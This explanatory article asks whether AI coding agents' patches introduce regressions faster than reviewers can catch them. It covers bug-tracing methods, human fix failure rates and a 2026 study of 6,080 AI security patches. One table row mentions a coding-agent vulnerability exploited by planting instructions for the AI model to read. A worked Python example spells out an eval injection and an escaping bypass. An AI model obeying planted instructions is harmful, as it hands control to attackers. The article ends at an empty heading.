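# Do AI-written patches introduce regressions faster than people can review them?

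## What a regression is and how it gets past review

A regression occurs when a change to a program makes something that used to work stop working or work worse. The Linux kernel documentation's *Reporting regressions* similarly defines it as something that ran fine with one version of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, but "works worse or not at all with a newer version", as long as the user configured both versions alike. Even a bug fix can cause a regression by breaking a neighbouring feature or opening a security hole. Before a fix reaches users, software projects commonly check it with automatic tests and review, in which someone other than the author reads the change.

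Until recently, people wrote nearly all fixes as well as reviewing them. Coding agents, which are AI systems that read a codebase, edit it, run commands and submit changes with little human help, now write fixes too. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) describes agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as flooding code repositories with proposed changes faster than anyone can establish that the changes are trustworthy. The worry is that agents will break working software faster than human reviewers can stop them. Testing this requires care about what counts as breakage and when it is counted.

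### Four ways a fix can turn out

Suppose a web application stores reports, each with one owner. This Python function shows a report to the person who asks for it, provided that person owns it:

```python
def show_report(user, name):
    report = reports.get(name)
    if report.owner != user:
        return "Access denied"
    return report.text
```

The page crashes when someone leaves the name blank. No report has a blank name, so the lookup returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", which has no owner. A deleted or misspelt name causes the same crash. Here are four patches a programmer might write in response. A plus sign marks a line the patch adds, and a minus sign marks a line it removes.

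```diff
# Clean fix
     report = reports.get(name)
+    if report is None:
+        return "Not found"

# Incomplete fix
     report = reports.get(name)
+    if name == "":
+        return "Not found"

# Fix that breaks other behaviour
     report = reports.get(name)
+    if report is None or report.text == "":
+        return "Not found"

# Fix that opens a security hole
     report = reports.get(name)
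-    if report.owner != user:
-        return "Access denied"
+    if report is None:
+        return "Not found"
```

All four cure the reported symptom. They differ on other requests:

| Version | Blank name | Deleted report | Owner's own empty report | Someone else's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Crash | Crash | Opens | Access denied |
| Clean fix | Not found | Not found | Opens | Access denied |
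| Incomplete fix | Not found | Crash | Opens | Access denied |
| Fix that breaks other behaviour | Not found | Not found | Not found | Access denied |
| Fix that opens a security hole | Not found | Not found | Opens | Opens |

The incomplete fix is a failure but not a regression, because a deleted report also crashed the page before the patch. The patch that hides empty reports causes a regression, because their owners could open them before. The patch that drops the ownership check causes a security regression, since any user can now read anyone's report. The clean fix adds a check on the result of an operation. *Toward an understanding of bug fix patterns* (Pan, Kim and Whitehead, 2008) lists this as one of 27 repair patterns extracted from the histories of seven Java projects.

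Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010) formalize this distinction in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* Let T be the set of inputs that trigger the bug, which in this example is every name with no report behind it. Let H be the part of T that the patched program handles correctly, and D the set of inputs outside T on which the patched program newly fails. They call H the coverage of the fix and D its disruption. An ideal fix has H = T and an empty D. A patch is an incomplete fix if H leaves out part of T, a regression if D is not empty, and both if it meets both conditions.

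One example comes from Rhino, an open-source JavaScript interpreter, which lacked support for a special method that should run whenever a program calls a method that does not exist. The programmer's first patch did not cover one mode of operation, so the bug remained in that mode. The programmer wrote in a comment that they had "no idea" what to do about it. The second patch covered that mode but failed the project's regression tests. The third fixed the bug and passed the tests. It was fewer than 100 lines long and took three months to reach.

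### From bug report to release

A bug report usually describes one symptom, in this case the crash on a blank name. The person or agent fixing it reproduces the crash, writes a patch and tries the blank name again. All three faulty patches to `show_report` would pass this check, and according to Gu and colleagues, programmers who see no error at this point often move on to the next task.

The author then submits the patch as a pull request, a proposed change that the project can test, discuss and merge into its main version or reject. Automatic tests run first. Suppose the project already has a test in which an owner opens an ordinary report, and the author adds one for the blank name. All four patches pass both. A test in which a stranger requests someone's report would have caught the security hole, and a test with an empty report would have caught the other regression, but only if someone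 had thought to write them. In the formal terms above, nobody can compute D directly, because nobody has a list of the right answers for every input. The test suite is a substitute for that list and is usually incomplete.

A human reviewer then reads the diff, which shows the added and removed lines. The deleted ownership check is visible there, and an attentive reviewer has a fair chance of objecting. The empty-report regression is harder to catch because nothing in the diff shows that users keep empty reports, so the reviewer has to know it already. Changes that break something in a file outside the diff are the hardest to catch. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from the Linux kernel. A developer changed a constant shared by several files, each of which then needed a unit conversion, and missed one of them. A reviewer could have checked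 every line of that patch and found nothing wrong, because the missed file was not in it.

The merged change reaches users in the next release, and someone who relied on the old behaviour discovers the regression when they run the new version. A user whose report comes up empty may complain the same day. A missing ownership check can go unnoticed much longer, because ordinary users have no reason to look in other people's reports and an attacker who finds the flaw has no reason to disclose it.

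For known regressions, the Linux kernel documentation's *Handling regressions* advises developers always to consider reverting the change that caused the problem, which is often the quickest and least dangerous fix. It also asks them to add a "Fixes:" tag to the fix, naming the commit (one recorded change in a project's history) that caused the regression. Researchers can use these tags to link bugs to the commits that caused them, which they have to work out for themselves in projects that don't routinely use such tags.

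### Tracing a bug back to its commit

The usual method is SZZ, which takes its name from Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It starts from a fix and works backwards. Take three commits that each touch the line computing how many 50-line pages a report needs:

```text
A   3 March    "Add report pages"              pages = ceil(lines / 50)
B   10 April   "Simplify page count"           pages = lines // 50
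C   2 May      "Fix #212: last page missing"   pages = (lines + 49) // 50
```

In Python `//` divides and rounds down, so commit B gives a 120-line report two pages when it needs three. A researcher running SZZ on this history would go through four steps:

1. Find the fixes. Commit C qualifies, because its message contains the word "Fix" and the number of a bug report.
2. List the lines that the fix removed or changed. Here that is the single line `pages = lines // 50`.
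3. Look up which commit last wrote that line before the fix. Git, the standard system for recording code history, has a command for this called `git blame`, and it returns commit B.
4. Discard candidates that cannot be the cause, such as most commits made after the bug report. If a user filed report 212 in late April, B stays.

B is correctly recorded as a bug-introducing commit because the fix rewrote the line that caused the bug. In real histories, the fix often doesn't change that line.

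Suppose somebody renames `lines` to `line_count` throughout the file between B and C. `git blame` then returns the harmless renaming. Reformatting and other tidying cause the same error. Later variants of SZZ are designed to skip such edits, with modest success. Lyu and colleagues ran six versions on 76,046 kernel fixes for which developers had named the causes in "Fixes:" tags. The basic version had a precision of 0.42 (the share of returned commits that were true causes) and a recall of 0.58 (the share of true causes that it returned). It returned an average of 1.76 commits per traceable fix, although 96% of the kernel fixes had exactly one cause.

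When a bug consists of missing code, the fix may only add lines, which leaves SZZ with no line to trace. The clean fix to `show_report`, which adds two lines, is an example, and 17.47% of fixes in the kernel data were like this. SZZ would miss the security hole too, since the natural repair is to put the ownership check back, and that also only adds lines. The cause is also not always near the fix. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who renames a function but forgets to update the code that calls it. The fix corrects the call, but the history of the call does not lead to the renaming. More than 13% of the causes that Lyu and colleagues examined shared no file with the fix. Some bugs were not introduced by any commit in the project, because the cause lay outside it. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) cites an estimate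 that these make up 15% of all bugs.

SZZ also relies on labels and keywords to find bug fixes. A keyword search would count "Fix typo in manual" as a bug fix and miss "Restore last page of long reports". In *Issues with SZZ*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019) checked this step by hand in 38 projects of the Apache Software Foundation, a large open-source organisation. Only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes were correctly identified, partly because people file requests for improvements as bugs. SZZ also missed about a fifth of the actual fixes. These errors matter for research on agents because Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared agents' pull requests with people's by searching commit messages for words such as "bug", "crash" and "broken", then tracing the results with an off-the-shelf version of SZZ. On the kernel data, that version had a precision of 0.43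 and a recall of 0.55.

The hardest error to correct for is that recent code looks cleaner than it is, because SZZ starts from fixes and so misses any bug that nobody has fixed yet. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) gives an example from the Apache project BookKeeper. One file appeared free of defects in releases 7 and 8 based on what was known by release 8, but counted as defective in both when it was judged again after release 11. Agents' patches are recent almost by definition. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data on 20 November 2025, about six months after the release of Codex, so bugs in even its earliest patches had only had that long to surface. They drew the human pull requests from the same periods, which makes the comparison between agents and humans sounder than either rate on its own.

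Even a perfect SZZ would count something slightly different from regressions. A bug in a new feature isn't a regression, because nothing that used to work has stopped working. Sometimes a bug also involves two commits. Kondo and colleagues found four cases in which an early commit contained a dormant mistake and a later one triggered it by changing how the program used that code. Their tests showed that in all four cases the program worked before the later commit and failed after it. By the kernel's definition, the later commit caused the regression, even though the earlier one contained the mistake.

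AI has made this tracing much more accurate. On a sample of kernel fixes, *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.54 for the 2005 method, 0.64 for the best method of 2025, and 0.77 to 0.81 for AI agents that search the history themselves. Kondo and colleagues got 0.771 from Claude Code on 79 Java fixes, against 0.392 for basic SZZ, and several of the apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. However, better tracing can't account for undiscovered bugs, and any rate calculated with the older tools is still subject to their errors.

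### Counting what escapes

Suppose authors submit N patches and a share p of them carries some given kind of fault. Call p the pre-review defect rate. Tests and reviewers between them stop a share c of the faulty patches, the catch rate. The number of faulty patches that escape is then

**N × p × (1 − c)**

As a made-up example, if 1,000 patches come in, 10% are faulty, and the checks stop 60% of the faulty ones, 40 faulty patches get through. The fault rate and the catch rate have to refer to the same kind of fault, since a test suite that catches most crashes may catch hardly any security holes. If reviewers tend to miss the same faults as the tests do, their catch rate will be lower on patches that have already passed the tests than on patches in general. A calculation that combines tests and review should use the lower rate for reviewers.

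A study that starts from merged patches measures a different quantity, the post-merge regression rate. In the invented example, if reviewers reject the 60 faulty patches they catch and accept everything else, the project merges 940 patches, of which 40 are faulty. Its post-merge rate is 40/940, or about 4.3%. That rate already includes the effect of review, so the number of escapes is the rate multiplied by the 940 merged patches. Multiplying by (1 − c) as well would count the same catches twice and reduce the 40 escapes to 16. The comparison by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues covers only merged pull requests, so its rates are post-merge rates. One cannot tell from a low post-merge rate alone whether the patches were good or the reviewers were strict.

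So far the catch rate has been a constant, but it depends on how much time reviewers have. Review capacity is the number of patches that a project's reviewers can examine properly in a given period. If 50 patches arrive each week and the reviewers can manage 40, the backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 520 after a year. The project can raise its capacity by hiring reviewers or automating some of their work. If arrivals still exceed capacity, it must let the backlog grow, limit submissions, or review less carefully.

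All three have drawbacks. While a fix waits in the backlog, users live with the bug, which may be an open security hole. Under the Linux kernel's documented guidelines, developers should fix severe regressions within two or three days of finding the cause. Limits on submissions keep out sound fixes along with faulty ones. Hasty review clears the queue, but c falls, so a larger share of faulty patches gets through just when there are more of them.

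The worry about AI patches therefore combines a claim about p, that an agent's fix is more likely to break something than a person's fix for a comparable bug, with a claim about N, that agents submit more patches than reviewers can properly read. Either could be true without the other, though people tend to conflate them. If agents wrote patches exactly as good as people's but tripled the number submitted, the number of regressions escaping review would triple at a constant catch rate, and would rise further once reviewers began to skim. Reviewers with time to spare, however, might catch nearly all the faults if agents wrote worse patches but few of them. Evidence on review queues helps test the claim about N, but testing the claim about p requires a human rate for comparison, because people's fixes also cause regressions.

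## How often fixes written by people go wrong

In *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2011) sampled fixes for bugs that had reached users in releases of four large operating systems: Linux, OpenSolaris, FreeBSD and a commercial system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users.

These rates count only bad fixes that passed testing and review and were merged. They also combine incomplete fixes with regressions, so the share that broke something new is presumably lower. According to *Incorrect bug fixes*, a 2011 blog post summarising the study, almost half of the bad fixes could cause crashes, hangs, data corruption or security problems.

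Concurrency bugs, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, were the hardest to fix. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of the fixes for them were incorrect. For example, two threads (sequences of instructions running side by side) might add 1 to the same counter at the same moment, so that one addition is lost. The usual fix is a lock, which makes each thread wait its turn. But if the first thread holds lock A while waiting for lock B, and the second holds B while waiting for A, both wait forever. This is called a deadlock, which the blog post lists as a common result of fixing concurrency bugs. A deadlock may depend on such rare timing that a test passes thousands of times without triggering it.

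Yin and colleagues also report that developers who had never touched the files involved wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, and that reviewers of incorrect fixes usually didn't know the code well either. This suggests that unfamiliarity with the code may lead to bad fixes, but the 27% doesn't measure how often newcomers' fixes fail. If newcomers also wrote 27% of the correct fixes, their fixes failed no more often than other developers' did.

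### Security fixes

Fixes for security holes are easier to trace because public databases link to them. For *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, Li and Paxson (2017) followed links to source code from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalogue in which each publicly disclosed vulnerability has a "CVE" number. They collected 4,080 fixing commits for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 open-source projects. They then searched each project's history for second attempts, counting any later commit whose message contained the CVE number or the first seven characters of the original commit's hash, the string that identifies a commit in Git.

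They ended up with 682 vulnerabilities that had more than one commit (that this equals the number of projects is a coincidence). For 242 of them, all the commits came within 24 hours, and Li and Paxson treated these as single fixes delivered in pieces. From the remaining 440 they drew 50 at random and read them by hand. In 26 cases the first fix was incomplete and in 17 it had introduced a new error, with 4 cases in both groups. The other 11 had only harmless follow-ups, such as documentation or tests. Scaling the sample up to all 3,094 vulnerabilities gives:

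```text
Incomplete          440/3,094 × 26/50 =  7.4%
Regressive          440/3,094 × 17/50 =  4.8%
At least one fault  440/3,094 × 39/50 = 11.1%
```

Li and Paxson round the share of security fixes that were incomplete to 7% and the share that were regressive to 5%. Both figures depend on which 50 cases were drawn. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) for 17 regressive fixes out of 50 runs from 22% to 48%, which puts the regressive share of all security fixes between 3.2% and 6.8%. The same calculation puts the incomplete share between 5.5% and 9.3%.

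Those intervals cover only sampling error. A larger uncertainty comes from the 2,412 vulnerabilities with a single known commit, which the calculation counts as successes. Someone who repairs a regression may not know that a security fix caused it, or may not mention the CVE number, and the search then misses it. If just 5% of those 2,412 fixes had caused a regression that nobody linked to them, there would be 121 more cases and the overall rate would rise from 4.8% to 8.7%. The 242 fixes completed within a day also count as successes, even if some broke something that a developer repaired that day. Li and Paxson collected their data in December 2016, when there had been little time to find faults in the newest patches. All of these errors lower the estimate, so 5% is best read as a lower bound.

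Part of the gap between this 5% and the 15% to 24% for operating systems comes from different definitions. Yin and colleagues counted a fix as bad if it failed in either way, so the figure to compare with theirs is 11%. They also didn't require a developer to have named the original patch in a commit message. The rest of the gap may come from the software, since operating systems are full of concurrent code, while the 682 projects were much more varied. The blog post quotes Capers Jones, a writer on software measurement, who estimates that about 7% of repairs contain a new defect but says the share has exceeded 20% in very complex and poorly structured programs.

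Li and Paxson found that security fixes are also smaller than other bug fixes. The median security fix changed 7 lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and 70% of security fixes touched only one file, compared with 55%. They leave open whether security fixes are more or less risky than others because their method misses so many failures, though one would expect a smaller change to break less.

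### Chains of regressions

A fix can introduce a new bug, and the fix for that bug can introduce another. In *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2019) collected 1,579 regressions reported in Linux versions 2.6.12 to 4.9. They matched these to the commits that caused and fixed them, mostly from the bug reports and sometimes with the SZZ algorithm. Of the 1,542 commits that fixed a regression, 60 also caused another one in the collection.

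That is 3.9%, close to Li and Paxson's figure despite the different method and type of bug. It is probably also too low. Xiao and colleagues were missing either the cause or the fix for 451 of the regressions, so they could not have seen every link. They also counted a new fault only if somebody reported it as a regression.

One chain of regressions began with a commit meant to set up a table that maps memory for Intel graphics chips. The commit caused crashes when the driver used entries that did not exist. A developer fixed this by restricting the driver to a valid range on two families of chips, but the new code failed to detect the table's size on a third family. The fix for that caused another regression. During the episode, Daniel Vetter, the driver's main developer, wrote that he wanted to avoid "a regression fix for a regression fix for a regression fix". The last repair came 290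 days after the first bug report.

Most of the 100 chains that Xiao and colleagues found contained only two bugs. In all, 133 bugs, or 8.4% of the total, were part of a chain. In version 2.6.24, a bug on a chain took about 2.4 times as long to fix as an isolated regression, and chains accounted for 43.6% of the total fixing time for regressions. Bad fixes probably don't explain all of the extra time. In 71% of chains the first bug was the hardest to fix, so difficult bugs may both take longer and lead to bad fixes.

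Drivers, power management and other kernel code that deals directly with hardware accounted for 85.8% of the bugs on the chains. Xiao and colleagues suggest that new devices force frequent changes to this code, and that less experienced developers probably write many of the drivers. They also found that 73.7% of the bugs on chains were faults in how a particular function worked, not memory or concurrency errors. They attribute this to developers having few tests for such functions and being unable to easily check a change on every kind of hardware. The largest cluster linked 14 bugs and 12 commits, all related to ACPI, the interface through which an operating system discovers hardware and manages power.

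### Newer counts

More recent studies cover many more patches, but their failure rates differ because they find failures in different ways. In *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) examined 8,100 security patches collected up to March 2023, before coding agents were in wide use. They first compared only code, ignoring commit messages, and marked a patch as suspect if a later commit changed the same place in the same function and either removed a line the patch had added or restored one it had removed. After checking the results by hand, they classed 476 patches, or 5.9%, as unreliable.

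This 5.9% rate misses some follow-up patches and includes others that were unrelated to security. When Woo and colleagues looked at 236 follow-up patches that developers had acknowledged, only 72% had reworked the lines of the original patch, so the method would miss many of the rest. They attributed security reasons to the follow-ups for only 239 of the 476 patches, or 3.0% of all patches studied. Other follow-ups fixed compilation errors or tidied the code. Three projects (Linux, the remote-desktop program rdesktop and the image editor ImageMagick) supplied 332 of the 476, so 5.9% is not the rate of a typical project. The study also does not support the idea that small patches are safer, since the unreliable ones added a median of 11 lines, against 13 for the others.

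*Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) covers 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches in the National Vulnerability Database. The database listed several patches for 1,646 of them, and three researchers read each of these cases. Many were innocuous, such as the 830 in which developers had to patch different branches or projects separately. The first fix was incomplete in 641 cases (2.6% of all 25,113 vulnerabilities) and introduced a new bug in 119 (0.5%).

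The 0.5% is a tenth of Li and Paxson's estimate, but much of the gap probably comes from undercounting. Qi and colleagues counted only the follow-ups that the database lists, and it omits most of them. Woo and colleagues found that public vulnerability databases disclosed 15.4% of the follow-up patches they had detected. When Li and Paxson added project histories to the database's own links, the share of vulnerabilities with several commits rose from 11.5% to 22.0%. *Beyond a Single Commit* (2026) reports a similar share, 23% (756 of 3,269 patches in 30 large projects), using a tool that reconstructs patches spread over several commits. In Qi and colleagues' data, the share is under 7%.

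Changes in record-keeping can also create a false trend. Qi and colleagues found no case after 2020 in which a first patch introduced a new vulnerability that was recorded under the same CVE number. They note that this coincides with stronger emphasis on the rules for assigning new numbers. If a vulnerability introduced by a patch gets its own number, it won't appear in a search for vulnerabilities with several patches.

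| Study | Fixes examined | What counted as a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Fixes for released bugs in four operating systems | Incorrect fix that affected users | 14.8% to 24.4% |
| Li and Paxson | Fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities | New error | About 5% |
| Li and Paxson | Fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities | Incomplete fix | About 7% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1,542 commits fixing Linux regressions | Another reported regression | 3.9% |
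| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 security patches | Later commit reworked the patch | 5.9% |
| Qi and colleagues | Fixes for 25,113 vulnerabilities | New bug, with the follow-up in the database | 0.5% |
| Qi and colleagues | Fixes for 25,113 vulnerabilities | Incomplete fix, with the follow-up in the database | 2.6% |

About 5% is a reasonable human baseline for regressions alone, though the true rate is probably higher. The rate for failures of any kind ranges from about 11% for security fixes to 24% for operating system fixes.

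All of these figures describe fixes that projects had already accepted. A fair comparison with unreviewed AI patches would need the defect rate before review, which none of these figures gives. The rates before and after review could differ greatly. If tests and reviewers had stopped half of the regressive patches and accepted all the sound ones, a post-merge rate of 5% would mean that 9.5% of the submitted patches were regressive.

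### How the mistakes happen

Many bad fixes are short and look reasonable. Qi and colleagues give an example from the Linux kernel, where an invalid name for a network device could crash the system. A developer added a call to a function that checks the name, and made the kernel give up if the function returned anything other than zero. But the function returns a negative number for an invalid name, and any other value means success. The patch therefore rejected most valid names too, which created a new way of denying service to users. The correction, slightly simplified, changed one condition:

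```diff
 err = dev_get_valid_name(net, dev, name);
-if (err)
+if (err < 0)
     goto err_free_dev;
```

A reviewer who saw only the first patch would have had little reason to object, because treating any non-zero value as an error is common. To catch the mistake, the reviewer would have had to look up the function or try a valid name.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, studied 26 failed security fixes in the kernel. They had finished the work by August 2022, so it too predates coding agents. Only 11 of the fixes left part of the original vulnerability open. The other 15 repaired it wrongly or introduced a new defect. They found the cases by searching 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases for words such as "incomplete" and "incorrect", so the sample provides good examples but can't be used to estimate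 how often fixes fail.

They describe three common causes. Some developers treated only the symptom. One removed a check that was crashing the kernel, which let the kernel release the same memory twice, itself a vulnerability. Others understood the fault but overlooked a second copy of it. For example, one fix covered several file systems but left out tmpfs. The third group understood the fault but made a new mistake while repairing it. One patch was supposed to clear two unused fields so that they would not leak old data from memory, but its author cleared the first field twice instead of clearing both.

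The overlooked copies are incomplete fixes, while the other two causes can also produce regressions. The third cause led to a regression in the Redis database in 2021. According to Woo and colleagues, Redis developers added a check to stop a number from overflowing, but the check could end the function early without freeing memory the function had just reserved, which caused a memory leak. The developers reverted the patch and wrote another that fixed both problems.

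Experience doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Qi and colleagues found that when a first patch introduced a new vulnerability, its committer was almost always a founder, core developer or early collaborator of the project. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, found that newcomers wrote many of the bad fixes they studied. These findings may not conflict, because neither accounts for how many fixes each group wrote overall. Senior developers may handle most security fixes, and therefore most of the bad ones.

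Review does not always catch faulty fixes. grsecurity's *The Life of a Bad Security Fix* follows a faulty Linux patch that passed code review and shipped in version 5.4 in November 2019. In January 2020, maintainers used the usual process for distributing security fixes quickly to copy the patch, including its bug, into all the stable kernels, which are older versions that still receive fixes.

### How long a bad fix lasts

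In Li and Paxson's sample, the median time between commits was 33 days for regressive fixes and 181.5 days for incomplete ones. These medians are rough because they come from only 17 and 26 cases, but a longer gap for incomplete fixes makes sense, since users notice a broken feature sooner than an open security hole. Until someone completes the fix, the project's users believe they are safe, while attackers can use the public patch to see where to look.

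Woo and colleagues found a median of 64 days and a mean of 168 for both kinds of failure combined. The mean is much higher because a few faults lasted for years. Liu and colleagues similarly report that most of the failed kernel fixes they studied were discovered within 50 to 200 days, but the one in which a developer forgot to clear a field went unnoticed for 1,564 days.

Repairs look much faster in Qi and colleagues' data than in Li and Paxson's. Where Qi and colleagues could measure the interval, 94% of the fixes that introduced a bug had their last patch within 30 days, and about half had it within a day. The difference is partly because Li and Paxson excluded vulnerabilities whose patches all arrived within 24 hours. But even without same-day repairs, 80% of the incomplete fixes in Qi and colleagues' data were finished within 30 days, compared with a median of half a year in Li and Paxson's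 sample. The database is probably the reason again, because its analysts seldom return to an entry after publishing it. A quick follow-up is therefore much more likely to be listed than one that arrives six months later.

Any count of bad fixes depends on how long the researchers wait. Nearly a third of the follow-ups that Woo and colleagues found came more than 100 days after the original patch. A study that checked the same patches at 100 days would have recorded those failures as successes. A study of AI patches merged only a few months ago would likewise miss failures that appear later.

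## An experiment with 6,080 AI patches for six security holes

In the summer of 2026, Off-by-1 Labs, the research group of the password-manager company 1Password, tested how often AI patches go wrong before anyone reviews them. It gave AI models security holes that maintainers had already repaired, then compared the results. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, August 2026) reports that only 26.0% of the patches closed the hole without causing other trouble. The acronym stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects", meaning patches that look like fixes but contain a fault.

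### How the experiment worked

The researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software:

| Software | What an attacker could do | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel ("Copy Fail") | Gain extra privileges on a machine they could already use | 7.8 |
| Google Chrome on macOS | Escape the sandbox that isolates web pages, with some action by the user | 8.3 |
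| ActiveMQ, a messaging server | Run code after logging in | 8.8 |
| Exim, a mail server | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Spring AI, a Java toolkit for AI applications | Run code without logging in | 9.8 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent | Run code by planting instructions for the AI model to read | 10.0 |

All six holes became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, Hoodlet says they chose recent cases because fixes that are six months old or more are usually in a model's training data, so the model may simply reproduce the known fix. The researchers also wanted difficult repairs, and in every case the maintainers' own fix had made non-trivial changes to several files, functions or code paths.

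The agents ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each model worked in three environments. In one it had a single attempt, in another it could check its patch with a validator and try again, and in the third it explored freely. Nine prompt templates varied how much the agent learned about the vulnerability and whether the information was right. The researchers ran each combination 20 times:

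**2 models × 6 vulnerabilities × 3 environments × 9 prompts × 20 runs = 6,480 attempts**

They then excluded 400 attempts in which the agent appeared to have searched for the maintainers' fix, which left 6,080. Counting all 400 as clean fixes would have raised the clean share only to about 31%, so the exclusion doesn't explain the low score.

Both models also graded every patch. The model that wrote the patch graded it in a fresh session, and the researchers averaged the two models' results. They gave the graders the maintainers' fix as the standard of correctness.

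### Failed fixes and regressions

The study's web page, 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), describes five possible outcomes. It reports that 26.0% of the patches were clean fixes and 20.1% fixed the hole but wrongly changed other behaviour. The other 53.9% left the hole open, opened a new one, or did both. Two summaries of the paper break down the 53.9%: Underhill's *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time* (2026) and Yamashita's (山下) *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」 1PasswordがChatGPT＆Claudeで6080件検証* (2026, in Japanese).

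| Outcome | Share of patches | Kind of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Hole closed, nothing else harmed | 26.0% | None found |
| Hole closed, other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% | Regression |
| Hole still open | 49.3% | Incomplete fix |
| Hole closed, new one opened | 2.3% | Security regression |
| Hole still open, new one opened | 2.2% | Incomplete fix and security regression |

The 53.9%, which led to headlines such as CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, consists mostly of incomplete fixes. About one patch in four (24.6%) caused a regression, with 20.1% changing other behaviour and 4.5% opening a new hole.

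That figure is rough. It may overcount regressions, because the behaviour changes range from rejecting valid input to replacing an allowlist (a list of what to let in) with a denylist (a list of what to keep out), which might not affect any user at first. But no class covers a patch that leaves the hole open and also breaks an ordinary feature, so some regressions are probably counted only as incomplete fixes.

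Even if a project could recognise and reject every patch that left the original hole open, it would keep 48.4% of the patches, and 46% of those would contain a regression. That regression rate is far higher than the roughly 5% of human security fixes that introduce a new error, but the human fixes had already passed review.

### Right and wrong guidance

According to 1Password, the share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the agents received only vetted, correct information about the vulnerability and its repair. It fell to 15% when they received wrong information about the cause or the repair.

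These two percentages probably measure different things. In August, Underhill reported a "fix-success" rate of 65.0% with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. Those rates are too high to be clean fixes, and presumably include patches that closed the hole but damaged something else. Yamashita, summarising the revised paper, gives lower figures for clean fixes alone:

| Guidance in the prompt | Fix success | Clean fix |
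|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.0% | 31% |
| None | 50.4% | 24.7% |
| Wrong | 15.2% | 7.4% |

In each row, clean fixes are about half the broader figure. 1Password's 15% therefore seems to belong in the "fix success" column, and wrong guidance cut clean fixes to about 7%.

A developer who gives an agent a wrong diagnosis therefore gets much worse results than one who gives it none. Yamashita reports that the models sometimes kept following a wrong instruction even when the output of their own tools contradicted it. More detailed prompts raised the fix success rate from 51.8% to 76.3%, but according to Underhill they did little to stop the models from introducing new vulnerabilities.

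### Fixes that block one attack

1Password classed more than a third of the patches that closed the hole as fragile, meaning that they blocked the route to a dangerous operation but left the operation in place. The Spring AI patches are an example. Spring AI passed users' text to an evaluator, which runs short expressions as code, so an attacker could write text that ran commands on the server. Both models often escaped selected characters, marking them so that the evaluator would read them as plain text. This stopped the attack described in the prompt, but a proper fix would have replaced the evaluator with a restricted one that can't run such commands.

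A few lines of Python can have the same weakness. Suppose the web application for reports lets users look up a label, and builds a rule from whatever they type:

```python
def has_label(labels, name):
    rule = "labels.get('" + name + "') == 'yes'"
    return eval(rule)
```

The function `eval` runs any text as Python code. If a user types `urgent`, the rule becomes `labels.get('urgent') == 'yes'`, as intended. But an attacker can type a quotation mark that ends the label early, then add a command. A fragile patch puts a backslash before each quotation mark, which tells Python to treat it as part of the label:

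```diff
 def has_label(labels, name):
+    name = name.replace("'", "\\'")
     rule = "labels.get('" + name + "') == 'yes'"
     return eval(rule)
```

Here is what happens to two attacks (Python ignores anything after a `#` outside quotation marks):

```text
Attacker types:    x') or delete_all() #
Before the patch:  labels.get('x') or delete_all() #') == 'yes'
                   Deletes everything
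After the patch:   labels.get('x\') or delete_all() #') == 'yes'
                   Looks for an oddly named label and finds none

Attacker types:    x\') or delete_all() #
After the patch:   labels.get('x\\') or delete_all() #') == 'yes'
                   Deletes everything
```

In the second attack, the attacker types a backslash and the patch adds another. Python reads the pair as one ordinary backslash, so the quotation mark ends the label again. A robust fix would replace the last two lines of the function with `return labels.get(name) == 'yes'`, which never runs the user's text as code.

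A reviewer could easily approve the fragile version. It adds one line that escapes quotation marks, which is a common precaution. The known attack now fails, and ordinary labels still work. The patch doesn't change the line that calls `eval`, and in a large program that line may be in a different file. To see the problem, the reviewer has to consider what other text could reach `eval`, and nothing in the bug report suggests doing so.

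Mierczuk and colleagues argue that judging such a patch with confidence often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. The agents' attempts were cheap by comparison, averaging $2.11 each with ChatGPT and $2.81 with Claude, including automatic validation. At a success rate of 26%, each clean fix cost roughly $8 to $11, but someone still has to work out which of about four patches is the clean one.

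Fragile patches are at worst incomplete fixes, so they don't add to the regression rate, but they reduce the number of sound repairs. Underhill reports that 37.5% of successful fixes were fragile. If the same share of clean fixes was fragile, only about 16% of all patches were both clean and robust. Hoodlet told Underhill that about 17% of the clean fixes addressed the root cause, but given this calculation, he probably meant 17% of all patches.

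### Errors in the grading

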